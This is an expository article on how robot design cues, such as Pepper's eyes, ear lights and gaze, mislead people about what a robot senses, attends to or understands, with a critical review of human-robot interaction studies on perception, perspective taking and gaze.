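# Design cues that mislead people about what a robot or interface can perceive

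## What does it mean for a design to misrepresent what a machine perceives?

Pepper, a humanoid robot that Aldebaran built to talk with people, has two large eyes, a mouth and ears. According to Aldebaran's *PEPPER- Technical Specifications*, its colour cameras are in the forehead and mouth, and its ears hold the loudspeakers. The microphones are on top of the head, according to Aldebaran's *User Guide*. A stranger will probably assume instead that Pepper sees with its eyes and hears with its ears.

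| Part of Pepper | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Forehead | One colour camera |
| Mouth | One colour camera |
| Eyes | Eight coloured lights each, with a pair of depth cameras behind them |
| Ears | A loudspeaker and ten blue lights each |
| Top of the head | Four microphones and three touch sensors |
| Base | Lasers, two sonars, two infrared sensors and three bumpers |

So Pepper's eyes are more than decoration, but two units with the same face can have different equipment inside. Maxtronics' *Stereo Camera*, a page in Pepper's software documentation, lists the pair of cameras behind the eyes for only one hardware version.

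The eyes, the ears and their lights are perception cues, which are visible, audible or written features from which people infer what a machine senses, attends to or understands. Cars, cameras and chat windows have them too. A design misrepresents what a machine perceives when the belief people ordinarily form from a cue does not match what the machine does. The mismatch can be unintended, and whether it amounts to deception, and of what type, is a separate dispute. It can arise simply because the cue and the sensor are different parts. On Pepper, they are also separate in software. Any program can use the module documented in Maxtronics' *ALLeds* to set the eye colour or run animations with names like "rotateEyes" and "randomEyes", whatever the cameras and microphones are doing.

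### What the sensors take in

A colour camera measures the red, green and blue light arriving from a scene, and software then has to find things in the picture. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (Robinson, Tidd and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes object detection, which locates something in the image, from classification, which identifies it. A depth sensor adds distance. Pepper's depth sensor uses two cameras side by side and calculates distance from how far an object shifts between their pictures, since near objects shift more than far ones. A laser scanner emits beams and measures their reflections, as *D4.1 Sensor Tests* (2025), from the research project CSSR4Africa, explains for Pepper. That is enough to detect an obstacle but usually not to identify it. Microphones turn sound into an electrical signal, and software can estimate a sound's direction by comparing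 the signals from several microphones.

Each camera has a field of view, the angle within which it receives light from the scene. For Pepper's colour cameras Aldebaran gives a horizontal angle of 54.4 degrees. If the camera points squarely at a straight line at distance *d*, half of that angle lies on each side of the centre, and the width it covers is

*w* = 2*d* tan(54.4° / 2) = 2*d* tan(27.2°) ≈ 1.03*d*.

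At one metre, the camera covers a width of about 1.03 metres. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, used tables 1.82 metres wide when they tested ways of showing people Pepper's field of view. From one metre away, the camera would miss some 40 centimetres at each end of such a table, and the robot would have to stand 1.77 metres back to cover the full width. A person standing one metre away would see both ends at once, because the table fills only about 85 degrees of a horizontal field of more than 180. Wang and colleagues describe someone who asks a robot busy at the middle of a table to pass a cup from the far end, and expects it to comply although the cup is outside the camera's view.

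The calculation assumes one camera and a still head. Pepper can turn its head 119.5 degrees to either side, and a turn of about 15 degrees would bring one end of the table into view while losing more of the other. The angle also varies with the hardware. Maxtronics' *Former 2D Cameras* gives 57.2 degrees for older units, which covers a width of 1.09 metres at a distance of one metre. The depth cameras behind the eyes have a wider field than the colour cameras. Aldebaran's specification gives 90.6 degrees, or 2.02 metres at the same distance, which would cover the whole table. Whether Pepper can see the cup therefore depends on the head's position and the camera used. The depth cameras may register an object at the end of the table that is missing from the colour image, which the recognition software may need.

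### Sensing, attention and understanding

A robot's cameras may capture an object without it affecting what the robot does, because sensing is only the first step towards understanding. Sensing is receiving a signal, attention is selecting part of it for processing, and understanding is drawing a correct conclusion from it. Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021), in *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, divide a robot's processing into similar stages and work through an invented example. A person points at a cup and says the word "cup". The robot's sensors capture sound, images and depth. Its software recognises the word, finds a pointing hand, works out which object the hand indicates, and turns the head towards that object. The person correctly concludes that the robot has noticed the cup, but cannot tell whether it has linked the word to the object. The robot does then store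 the two together, but it gives no sign of this. The head turn is therefore good evidence of attention, but not of understanding.

Pepper's eye lights raise the same difficulty. According to Aldebaran's *Interacting with Pepper*, rotating navy blue means the robot is listening, and green means it has stopped listening and is processing what someone said. White or pale blue means it is not listening, either because it is speaking or because it has detected nobody.

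"Listening" means less here than it would for a person. As Maxtronics' *ALSpeechRecognition* explains, a programmer gives the speech recogniser a list of phrases, and the recogniser returns the entry that best matches the sound, with a confidence estimate. Someone who sees blue eyes and asks a question that is not on the list would be wrong to expect the robot to understand it, even though the microphones are picking it up. Researchers have since connected Pepper to large language models, which need no such list, so the same blue light can now accompany very different abilities.

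The white light, by contrast, understates what Pepper can hear. Aldebaran notes on the same page that a Pepper which has not yet seen a person may still understand a few words, such as its name or "hello". Maxtronics' *ALBasicAwareness*, which documents the software that makes the robot look at people, lists any perceived sound among the stimuli that can draw its gaze. Neither would be possible with the microphones off. "Not listening" therefore describes the speech recogniser at most, and a visitor who takes white eyes to mean that the microphones are off is mistaken.

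A robot may also fail to attend to something it senses. The awareness software has a "FullyEngaged" setting, in which it ignores new stimuli while it is tracking one person. A second visitor who waves from the side may be plainly visible in the camera image and get no reaction. In the default setting any stimulus can distract the robot, but its face looks the same in both settings until somebody waves.

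Two further facts matter to anyone near a sensor: whether the machine records the signal (keeps it) and whether it transmits the signal (sends it elsewhere). Neither can be inferred from the other facts. A machine can act on a word and discard the sound at once, or store an hour of conversation without understanding any of it. Pepper has Wi-Fi, but its colour code has no colour for recording or transmitting. Designers do not always distinguish listening from recording. Fraunhofer IAO's *Speech recording*, a design pattern for robots, discusses lights and moving ears both as signs that a robot is listening and as signs that it is recording speech.

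Later software for Pepper signals some of the steps separately. Aldebaran's *Managing Conversation Feedbacks* describes a scheme in which the robot's shoulders turn blue while it listens, and a bar on its tablet shows an animation when it detects a voice, a question mark when it has not understood, and the recognized text when it has. A user can see which step failed and knows whether to speak up or rephrase. "Understood" still overstates what the text shows, which is only the words the software recognized, not how it will interpret them. The newer scheme also moved the listening light from the eyes to the shoulders, so a user who learned the older signals will look in the wrong place.

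### Four kinds of error

An overstating cue suggests a perceptual ability or activity that the machine lacks. Maxtronics' *ALAutonomousLife advanced* describes a feature of the Pepper robot called the "Thinking Expression". While Pepper loads an activity that a user has requested, it gestures, hums and says phrases such as "let's see". When loading finishes, it announces "I found it!" or something similar. The stated purpose is to let users know that they have to wait. They do have to wait, but the cues suggest that the robot is searching or remembering when it is loading a program.

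With an understating cue, or no cue, people miss an ability or activity that the machine has. A program that calls Pepper's speech recogniser directly, bypassing the usual dialogue software, does not trigger the listening lights. Programmers can also use the *ALSpeechRecognition API* to switch off both the light animation and the beeps that mark the start and end of recognition. In either case, the robot can be processing speech while it looks idle. The robot's body can also understate what it perceives. According to Aldebaran's *BasicAwareness*, a Pepper that has a map of its surroundings has "(almost) 360°" awareness through the sensors in its base, but someone standing behind it sees the back of a head and has no reason to suspect that the robot can sense them.

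Some cues correctly indicate that a robot has a sense but misrepresent its location or direction. Fraunhofer IAO gives Pepper's illuminated ears as an example of how to show that a robot is listening, but the ears contain the loudspeakers. This makes little difference to a visitor who bends down to speak into one, because the microphones are on the same head. Ears on both sides also suggest that Pepper can hear in all directions, but Aldebaran warns users that its "hearing area is narrow" and asks them to stay in front of it. The position of the cameras could matter more, because a person who covers the robot's eyes to avoid its cameras leaves the two colour cameras uncovered.

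The direction a robot faces can mislead people even when its sensors turn with its head. When an animation needs the motors in Pepper's neck, the awareness software pauses its tracking until the motors are free. Because the cameras turn with the head, the face still shows roughly where they point, but it no longer shows whom the software is following.

Timing is the remaining source of error, because a cue can lag behind the sensor or stay on after the sensor has stopped or failed. The lag is harmless in the Thinking Expression, where the robot finishes its loading sentence even if the activity loads partway through. It is worse when a light stays on after its sensor fails. If a program set Pepper's eyes to blue through the light module and the microphones then failed, the eyes would stay blue until another command changed them, and people would go on talking to a robot that could not hear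 them. Pepper's blinking does indicate that it is interacting, and a pink tint indicates that it sees someone. But Maxtronics' *ALAutonomousBlinking* sets the gap between blinks at a random one to seven seconds, so the timing of a particular blink carries no information, although a person who has just finished a sentence could easily take it as a response.

### Why designers add such cues

One reason is turn-taking. Pepper's software treats a pause as the end of a sentence, so the robot may miss the rest of a question if the user hesitates. Users therefore need a way to tell when it has stopped listening, and the beeps mark when they can speak. By default the robot also moves slightly while it listens, which Aldebaran says is meant to let people know that it is listening.

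Frijns and colleagues argue that cues also help people anticipate a system's next action by showing what it is doing and why. They cite a stronger claim by Krämer and colleagues that robot designers have no real alternative to drawing on human communication, because people will expect robots to communicate in the ways people do with each other.

Designers also add cues to make a robot likeable, as Pepper's documentation openly states. Pepper blinks so that a wide-eyed stare does not make users uncomfortable, according to Aldebaran's *AutonomousBlinking*. SoftBank Robotics, which marketed the robot, told developers never to turn the eyes red, because red can make Pepper look angry. Maxtronics' *Autonomous Abilities* gives the purpose of the blinking, small idle movements and eye contact as "to keep the robot alive at all times". The first aim Aldebaran lists for the awareness software is that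 the robot "seems aware of his surroundings", and the second is detecting people. A designer could achieve much of the first aim without the robot detecting anyone.

This works because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human abilities and states of mind to nonhuman things. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of three robots that differed in how human they looked, treats it as established that appearance affects which abilities people think a robot has. People form a mental model, a working idea of what the machine can do and how it works, which they use to explain its behaviour and predict what it will do next. A face lets them apply the model they already have of other people. This takes seconds and no manual, and it mostly helps, because they stand in front of the robot, speak to it and wait for an answer.

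The borrowed model also brings assumptions that nobody checked against the hardware, such as a 180-degree field of view and working ears. Fluent speech adds another, because it invites people to talk back at a level the robot may not be able to follow. Frijns and colleagues point out that producing complex speech has been much easier for robots than recognising it. Designers cannot solve the problem just by removing the cues, because a Pepper with no lights, beeps or movements would mislead people less but leave them to guess when to speak.

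## Do people assume that a robot sees and hears as a person does?

Anyone who steps in front of a moving robot has to guess whether it has noticed them. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, use the term "perceptual belief problem" for the difficulty of inferring what a robot has come to know or believe about its surroundings through sight or hearing. The problem is mild between two people, because they have roughly the same eyes and ears and each can imagine standing where the other stands. A robot may have a narrower view than a person, a wider one or none at all, and its appearance is a poor guide to which, as Pepper shows.

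People who don't know what a robot can perceive might assume that it perceives whatever a person in its place would, or they might guess. The difference matters to a designer because only the assumption produces errors in a predictable direction.

### The ball behind the curtain

Thellman and Ziemke ran four experiments with 155 participants, who watched videos of a Pepper robot with two containers in front of it. An experimenter put a ball in the left container. A curtain then closed off the robot's view, and the experimenter silently moved the ball to the right container. Finally the robot had to answer a question about where the ball was by pointing with one of its arms. (Left and right are the viewer's throughout.)

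An eye tracker recorded whether viewers glanced at one of the arms before it moved. People tend to look ahead to where they expect something to happen, so a glance at the left arm means the viewer expects the robot to point to the left container, where the ball was when the curtain closed. Such a viewer must think the robot missed the switch. A glance at the right arm means the viewer thinks the robot knows about the switch. The method avoids asking viewers for their opinions about robots, and psychologists have used the same kind of task with two-year-olds. The method seems to have worked in a practice trial, where 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm. The robot itself perceived nothing in any of the videos, so the experiments measure only what viewers expected of it.

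Thirty people watched each of three versions.

| Version | Arm to expect if the robot perceives as a person does | Glances |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque curtain, silent containers | Left | 11 of 13 to the left |
| Transparent curtain, silent containers | Right | 6 of 10 to the right |
| Opaque curtain, noisy containers | Right | 8 of 8 to one arm (printed as the left, interpreted as the right) |

With the opaque curtain, most viewers who glanced at an arm expected the robot not to have seen the switch. If they had been guessing, a split at least that lopsided would have occurred about 2% of the time. With a clear shower curtain, which a person could easily see through, the glances split about as they would by chance.

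The third version tested hearing. Each container made its own sounds when the experimenter opened it, dropped the ball in or closed it, and viewers had learned these sounds during the practice trials. A person behind the curtain would have known at once that the ball had moved. This takes understanding as well as hearing, because the listener has to connect each sound with a container and realise that it bears on the question. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that viewers credited the robot with both.

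As printed, however, the result has all eight glances going to the left arm, which would mean that viewers expected the robot not to have heard. Thellman and Ziemke's best evidence for a human template would then count against it. "Left" is probably a misprint for "right", because their discussion depends on the glances going to the right arm, and they make a similar slip elsewhere when they call the transparent curtain opaque.

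### Watching the robot, and reading about it

In the third experiment, the viewers of the two silent versions watched five trials in which the ball moved back and forth between the containers. The robot's answers now contradicted the assumption that it saw as a person does. It pointed to the ball's real location every time from behind the opaque curtain, but failed to from behind the transparent one.

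In the first trial, 26% of predictions were correct, which is worse than guessing. The correct predictions in the first experiment came only from the 2 of 13 viewers who expected the robot to see through the opaque curtain and the 4 of 10 who expected it not to see through the transparent one. In the next four trials, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% of predictions were correct. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unusual senses by watching it.

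Most of the improvement came after a single observation, but the 64% accuracy at that point was 14 correct predictions out of 22, which is hard to tell from guessing. So one surprising answer took viewers from mostly wrong to roughly unsure, and further answers improved their predictions somewhat. The later gains may not show that viewers understood what the robot could see. The ball alternated between the containers, so the robot's pointing arm alternated too, and a viewer who noticed only that pattern would have scored well.

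For the fourth experiment, Thellman and Ziemke recruited 65 new people and showed each person all three versions. Before each video, about half read a statement about the robot's abilities, for example that it could see through structures that humans cannot. Those who read a statement made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), against 16 out of 36 (44%) for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke suggest that people's assumptions may have been too strong for the statements to change.

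That seems too strong, because the data are compatible with a large benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, which treats each glance as independent, runs from 4 percentage points worse to 41 points better. In the opaque trial alone, the statement raised correct predictions by 42 points (p = .020), which is suggestive but would not be significant after a strict correction for testing three trials separately. The statements may also have undermined one another, because they described three robots that looked the same. The first could see through opaque things, the second could not see through transparent things, and the third could not see through opaque things.

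All four experiments produced few usable glances. On average, only 38% of the participants in a trial looked at either arm before it moved, and in the hearing test only 8 out of 30 did. Thellman and Ziemke had planned for about 30 glances per test, and they acknowledge that low statistical power could explain the transparent result. With six glances out of ten, the true share of viewers who expect the robot to see through the curtain could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The method may also leave out the most uncertain viewers, because someone with no idea which arm will move has little reason to look at either one.

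Thellman and Ziemke used videos of a single robot model, and they say they do not know whether the results hold for other robots or for real encounters. They think it likely, citing a review of two decades of research in which people's ability to infer beliefs hardly depended on whether the character was a doll, a drawing or a real person. This is only partly reassuring, because listeners can normally assume that a doll in a story is supposed to see, but whether a robot can see is in doubt.

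### Snackbot's camera

People who assume that a robot sees and hears as a person does can also underestimate what it perceives. In 2011 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues reported interviews with ten people about Snackbot, a robot that delivered snacks in a workplace. Few of them could name the robot's sensors or locate them, and they were surprised that a camera on its head gave it an all-round view.

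These people's surprise implies that they had expected something else, not just that they didn't know where the sensors were. They seem to have expected a camera that looks where the head faces, as eyes do. If so, the head was an understating cue, because it suggested a blind area behind the robot that did not exist. This mistake is easy to overlook in everyday use because a robot may never do anything to show that it sees someone behind it. By contrast, a robot that can't see a ball through a clear curtain reveals this when it points to the wrong container.

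Ten interviews are too few to establish how common the mistake is. But unlike the curtain videos, the interviews involved people who had a robot working among them, and their familiarity with it had evidently not taught them what it could see.

### What a pair of eyes adds

If people start from a human template, eyes are an obvious candidate for what triggers it. Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster studied a related question in *The impact of eyes on attributions of agency and experience in humanoid robots*: whether eyes affect how much agency (thinking and self-control) and experience (the capacity to feel) people attribute to robots. They used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, with two versions of each robot, one with eyes and one without. According to Dolan's *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (2026), 200 people in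 the first experiment each saw 24 pictures and answered four questions about every robot on a scale from one to nine.

In Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025), robots with eyes got higher ratings on both measures than robots without them, whether the eyes were on a screen or built into the face. The difference was larger for robots with childlike proportions.

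A second experiment, with 100 new participants, used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair pictures with words. People were quicker to pair robots that had eyes with words such as "autonomous" or "emotional", and robots without eyes with words such as "mindless" or "unfeeling". Hietanen takes this as a sign that eyes affect people before they have time to reflect. But an association is weaker than a belief. Someone can quickly pair eyes with feeling and still deny that any robot feels.

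The study did not ask participants what they thought the robots could perceive, which is its main limitation for this question. heise's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes* lists questions about self-control, deliberate action, telling right from wrong, emotion, personality and consciousness. A participant could have thought that the eyeless robots saw well through cameras and still have rated them as less conscious. Linnunsalo also points out that the pictures were static, so the effect might differ with a robot that moves or speaks.

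An earlier experiment with a physical robot suggests that the effect is not limited to pictures. In *Robots with Display Screens* (2013), Broadbent and colleagues varied what a robot's screen displayed. People attributed more agency and experience to the robot when the screen showed a face than when it showed none. These attributions did not differ significantly between the more humanlike face and the less humanlike one, so a rough face may be enough.

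Hietanen's group measured people's bodily reactions when they made eye contact with a humanoid robot. In Tampere University's *Study predicts smooth interaction between humans and robots*, Hietanen concludes from these reactions that people know the robot is a lifeless machine and yet "treat it instinctively as if it could see us". This would mean that the assumption that a robot sees as a person does is partly a reflex, which people can have even if they would not endorse it.

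### Counting dots from the robot's side

Researchers can test for such a reflex with experiments on visual perspective taking, which means working out what someone else can see or how it looks to them. In the most common version, the dot task, a participant sees a picture of a room with dots on two walls and a figure in the middle facing one wall. The participant has to check, as fast as possible, whether a given number matches the number of dots in the room. People tend to be slower and make more mistakes when some of the dots are behind the figure, even though they are counting from their own point of view and the figure is irrelevant. Psychologists call this an altercentric intrusion, because somebody else's perspective seems to interfere with the participant's own.

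Studies disagree on whether a robot's perspective intrudes on people's own judgments as a human's does. Xiao and colleagues' *People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective of Humanoid Robot Avatars* (2021) found intrusions from human figures but not from humanoid robots. (Level 1 concerns what another can see, and level 2 how it looks to them.) *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (2025) repeated the design with 120 people and then with 113. The researchers deliberately chose a less humanlike robot, with a box-shaped torso on wheels, and expected it to interfere less than a person would. The robot did interfere, and the difference between robot and human was not significant. In the first experiment, however, the effect on response times was smaller for the robot (0.17 standard deviations) than for the man in the same position (0.43).

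Most of the evidence suggests that a robot causes the intrusion because it looks as if it can see, rather than because people believe that it can. Zeppelin University's *New Publication in the International Journal of Social Robotics* summarises an experiment in which Basil Wahn and colleagues showed participants a humanoid robot with either a humanlike or an artificial head, switched either on or off. All four combinations produced the intrusion. A red light told participants when the robot was off, and a robot that is off cannot see, so the intrusion is unlikely to have depended on a belief that it could.

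Eyes do not seem to be necessary either. The artificial head was a camera, and Wahn and Berio found in a separate set of experiments that a camera also triggers perspective taking, while animal-like features do not. Since people know that animals can see, the animal result is hard to explain if perspective taking depends on believing that something can see. It fits better with the view that people respond to things they associate with a human observer. In *Humans take the visuospatial perspective of robots and objects*, Wahn and Wiese (2025) extend the same idea beyond robots to objects that imply social presence.

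People looking at a 6 on a table sometimes call it a 9, which is how it looks to someone sitting opposite. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Currie, McDonough and colleagues (2024) review experiments in which people did this more often the more human a robot looked, even if they believed it had little mind or ability to see. People also did it more often when a video showed the robot reaching for the number than when it showed the robot only gazing at it.

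Beliefs about whether a robot can see do have some effect, however. Blech and Liepelt's *Level 1 Visual Perspective Taking* reports two experiments, each with 86 people. Participants saw a human or robot figure with transparent goggles, opaque goggles or none, and were told accordingly whether it could see. When they counted from their own position, the figure's perspective led to more errors but not slower responses. Their own view also interfered when they counted from the figure's position, but only when the figure could supposedly see. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot.

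Students at the Technical University of Berlin and other institutions tried to separate the effect of a robot's eyes from the effect of believing it can see in *Can It See or Just Look?* (Fărăgău, Boudhar and colleagues, 2025). A robot with eyes slowed people's counting, while one without eyes did not. But the students had also told participants that the eyeless robot could not see, so either the missing eyes or that belief could explain the result. The difference between the two robots was also not significant, with 18 people in each group. Testing an eyeless robot that people believed could see would have helped separate the two effects, but that group had only three participants.

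The dot task also has a simpler explanation that involves no perspective taking. A head or body that points to the left draws attention to the left, so dots on the right take longer to count. Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, argue that such general processes explain the apparent perspective taking, and the experimenters who used the box-shaped robot also favour this explanation of their results. It would explain why a robot that is switched off affects counting as much as one that is on, since both face the same way. It explains the results for the animal-like robot less well, unless people found it harder to tell which way that robot was facing.

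Nearly all of this work used pictures on a screen. When Currie and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2024, they knew of only one experiment with robots physically present, and it had failed to show that people took a robot's perspective.

### How much is template and how much is uncertainty

In Thellman and Ziemke's study, a clear majority expected the robot not to see through an opaque curtain. This is little evidence that people assume a robot sees as a person does, because people who assumed it sees like a camera would give the same answer. The transparent curtain cannot separate the two assumptions either, because a person and an ordinary camera can both see through it. It can test whether people make either assumption with confidence. On ten glances viewers were evenly split, which suggests that they were all unsure, but the split could also come from two groups who were each quite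 certain.

The noisy containers help show whether people use human hearing as a template for a robot's. A microphone alone would not let a robot work out that a particular rattle means a ball has changed places, so if all eight glances did go to the right arm, those viewers were assuming that Pepper understood the sound as a person would. Snackbot's camera is the other informative case, because a panoramic camera, unlike a person, can see behind itself. Both cases support the idea that people assume a robot perceives as a person does, but the evidence from each is very limited in size.

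Kopecka and Such used a larger sample in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. They showed each of 180 people one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect it to give for various chores. The robots ranged from Toyota's Human Support Robot, an arm on a base that scores under 10 out of 100 for human likeness, to Nadine, which scores almost 97. For all three robots, most of the 1,800 answers referred to mental capacities, chiefly perception, desire and thinking, although the more humanlike robots drew more such answers. A typical answer was that the robot "saw creases in the fabric". People sometimes mentioned sensors instead. But the study also counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, and a person who says the robot "saw" creases may mean only that it somehow detected them. The answers therefore show that people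 describe robots in human terms, but not that they expect robots to have human abilities.

People do seem to use a human template when they describe robots, and perhaps when they react quickly to bodies and faces. But when they think about what a particular robot can perceive, they probably believe in that template less firmly than Thellman and Ziemke suggest. One contrary answer from the robot brought viewers close to guessing, which is not how people treat an assumption they hold firmly. Wang and colleagues later found that people without a visual aid judged what was in Pepper's view with 66% accuracy, which also leaves room for considerable uncertainty. The same person may feel watched by a robot's eyes and, if asked, have very little idea what it can see.

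## What does a robot's gaze lead people to believe about its attention?

Many robots can move their eyes or head, and this movement suggests both that the robot can see and what it is looking at. The same inference usually works with people, because they have to point their eyes at something to see it sharply. Hessels and Fang (2026), in *A visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics*, call equating gaze with visual attention the "eye–mind" assumption. They reject it even for people, who can attend to something out of the corner of an eye. The assumption is even less reliable for robots, whose eyes and sensors may point in different directions. Below, a robot "looks at" something if its eyes or head point towards it, whether or not its cameras do.

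A robot's gaze can affect people in three ways that are easy to confuse. Their attention may shift to where the robot is looking, they may use its gaze to predict what it will do or say next, and they may believe that it sees what it is looking at. The first two effects can occur without the belief that the robot sees. People's attention follows an arrow on a wall, and they predict a car's turn from its indicator, without believing that either one sees.

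### Where a robot's gaze comes from

The iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot from the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), has cameras in its eyes. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, describe how it makes eye contact. Software searches the camera images for a person's eyes, and a controller calculates how to turn the robot's neck and eyes toward them. The eyes take 200 milliseconds to move into position and the neck takes 400. This kind of gaze depends on what the robot detects, which doesn't have to be a face. *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms* (2026) lists speech, gestures, brightness, colour and motion among the stimuli that a robot's attention system can process.

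A programmer can instead store the gaze directions in advance and time them to the robot's speech or movements. If a cup is always in the same place, the robot can point its eyes at it with its cameras off. A hidden operator can also control the robot, so that it seems to notice what the operator has noticed. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method.

Experimenters also combine these methods. In one of Marchesi and colleagues' experiments, software used iCub's cameras to locate the visitor's face and make eye contact, while an operator played the robot's recorded greetings. The visitor had no way to tell which behavior was automated.

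Someone facing a robot often can't tell whether it has detected their eyes or is looking at a preset point. When iCub's software failed to find a person's eyes, the robot looked at where a seated person's eyes would be, which would also look like eye contact. According to Hessels and Fang, people feel looked at anywhere within a cone about 4 to 9 degrees wide around the line of a gaze, and when unsure, they tend to assume they are being looked at. At a distance of one metre, the cone is between 7 and 16 centimetres across, so a preset gaze would still feel like eye contact if the person moved their head slightly. A face on a flat screen needs even less precision, because if its eyes point straight ahead, it seems to look at everyone in front of it, as a portrait does.

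A person could learn more about whether a robot is tracking them by walking a few steps to the side, because its gaze would follow them if it used a face tracker but not if it was scripted. However, an operator watching on video could also make the gaze follow them, and a tracker can fail. Marchesi and colleagues excluded 20 of the 72 people who met the sociable version of iCub in Singapore, some because the robot could not recognise faces behind masks and others because its joints failed.

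Lifelike movement is also a poor test of whether a robot can detect someone. Hessels and Fang cite an experiment in which people felt more directly looked at by a robot when its eyes and head moved together as a human's do. A designer can coordinate these movements without improving the robot's ability to detect anyone.

### Following the gaze

Psychologists use a method called gaze cueing to test whether people follow a gaze. A face looks to one side, and then a target such as a letter appears on that side or the other. If people respond faster when the target appears where the face looked, their attention has probably followed the gaze. In many of these experiments, the target appears where the face looked only half the time, so following the gaze brings no advantage. If people still respond faster to targets on that side, they probably find the gaze hard to ignore.

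In *Robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention*, Admoni, Bank and colleagues (2011) compared five cues: a photograph of a face, a line drawing of a face, an arrow and the gaze of two robots. Zeno has a humanlike face, while Keepon looks more like a small yellow snowman. People could read a direction from all five cues, but the robots' gaze did not reflexively shift their attention in that direction, as the other cues did. Zeno did no better than Keepon.

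Experiments with iCub have since found that a robot's gaze can draw attention, at least under some conditions. In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues used a robot whose gaze did not predict where the target would appear, and found a cueing effect only when the robot had made eye contact first. Marchesi and colleagues later repeated a similar experiment from Italy in Singapore. On each trial, iCub either made eye contact or looked down for two seconds, then turned towards one of two screens. One second after its head started to move, a T or a V appeared on one of the screens, and the participant had to identify it.

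The table shows how much faster people responded when the letter appeared where the robot had looked.

| Participants | After eye contact | After the robot looked down |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (32 people) | 14 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Singapore (35 people) | 17 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |

These differences are small for responses that took nearly half a second, but eye contact reliably increased them (p = .002), and the two countries did not differ significantly. The findings may not contradict the 2011 result, because reflexive shifts of attention occur mainly when the target appears very soon after the cue, and a full second gives people time to follow the robot's gaze deliberately.

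The experiment also shows that whether people follow a robot's gaze depends little on what they believe it can see. The robot turned before any letter appeared, and it turned the wrong way half the time. People's attention followed its gaze even though the gaze could not have reflected knowledge of the letter.

### Predicting what the robot will do

In *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues, 2009), 26 students played a guessing game with a robot. The robot "picked" one of 14 objects on a table, and the student tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The researchers had noticed that human players often glance at their chosen object just before they answer, so they programmed the robot to do the same in half of the eight rounds. In those rounds, it glanced at the object for 400 milliseconds before two of its first three answers. In the others, it waited for as long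 as a glance would have taken. The robot needed no perception to do this, since its glances were scripted and an operator chose its answers because it had no speech recognition.

Students needed fewer questions (p = .04) and less time (p = .02) in rounds when the robot glanced, but they probably could not tell exactly where it was looking. In a follow-up test, 12 people tried to name the object that each of three players had glanced at. They were right 32% of the time for Robovie, a robot with stylised features, 40% for Geminoid, an android that closely resembles a man, and 38% for a real person. Random guessing would have been right 7% of the time. A glance therefore seems to narrow down the options, and a robot's glance may do this about as well as a person's.

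Mutlu and colleagues infer that the students read an intention into the glances. A simpler explanation is that a glance at the red cup drew the student's attention to it, and the student then asked about it. Staudte and Crocker, in *When Robot Gaze Helps Human Listeners*, call these the intentional and attentional accounts. The guessing game does not show which is right. Students who reported noticing the glances did no better than those who didn't, which would make sense either if attention simply followed the robot's eyes or if people read intentions unconsciously. Several students noticed Robovie's glances but said they had not taken them as intentional.

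The glances significantly sped up guessing with Geminoid but not with Robovie. Mutlu and colleagues conclude that a more humanlike face conveys intentions better, but they tested the effect separately for each robot, and finding a significant effect for only one doesn't show that the robots differ. Only the students who owned pets, about half of the group, benefited from the glances. That might be because pet owners are used to reading an animal's behaviour, as the researchers suggest, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

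People also use a robot's gaze to work out what it is talking about. Staudte and Crocker (2011) tracked people's eyes while they watched videos of a robot looking at objects and describing them. As soon as the robot's gaze began to move, viewers used it to narrow down which object the robot might mean. This is sensible whether or not the robot can see, because a script can point the eyes at an object just before the robot mentions it.

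Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, studied prediction during handovers. They first filmed people handing each other bottles of water 120 times. In 68% of the handovers, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands. In another 13%, the giver looked there and then up at the receiver's face. The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot with a movable head, and compared them with a version in which the head stayed down. The arm always stopped at the same place, 2.02 seconds after it began to move. The analysis included 96 of the 102 people who took bottles from the robot.

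When the robot looked at the handover place, people reached for the bottle after 1.91 seconds on average, slightly before the arm had stopped. When its head stayed down, they reached after 2.54 seconds, a large difference of about one standard deviation. When the robot looked at the place and then at the person's face, they reached after 2.26 seconds, which was not significantly different from either of the other averages.

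The robot's gaze affected when people acted, but it is less clear what they learned from it. A head pointed at the floor is also a cue, and may have made people wait. Moon and colleagues also ask whether a robot that looked straight at the person's face would have had the same effect, in which case the timing of the head movement might matter more than its direction. In *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers* (2014), Zheng, Moon and Gleeson analysed video of 97 people frame by frame. They confirmed the effect on timing and found that the robot's gaze also changed where people looked.

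Participants' written comments afterwards come closer to expressing a belief about perception. One person liked it when the robot looked at them because it "confirms it's good to take". But pressure sensors in the robot's fingertips controlled when it let go, by measuring how much of the bottle's weight the person had taken. The direction of its head had no effect on the release. The mistake is harmless if the arm is already in place, but Moon and colleagues warn that someone who grabs an object before the robot is ready to release it may pull hard and damage or drop it.

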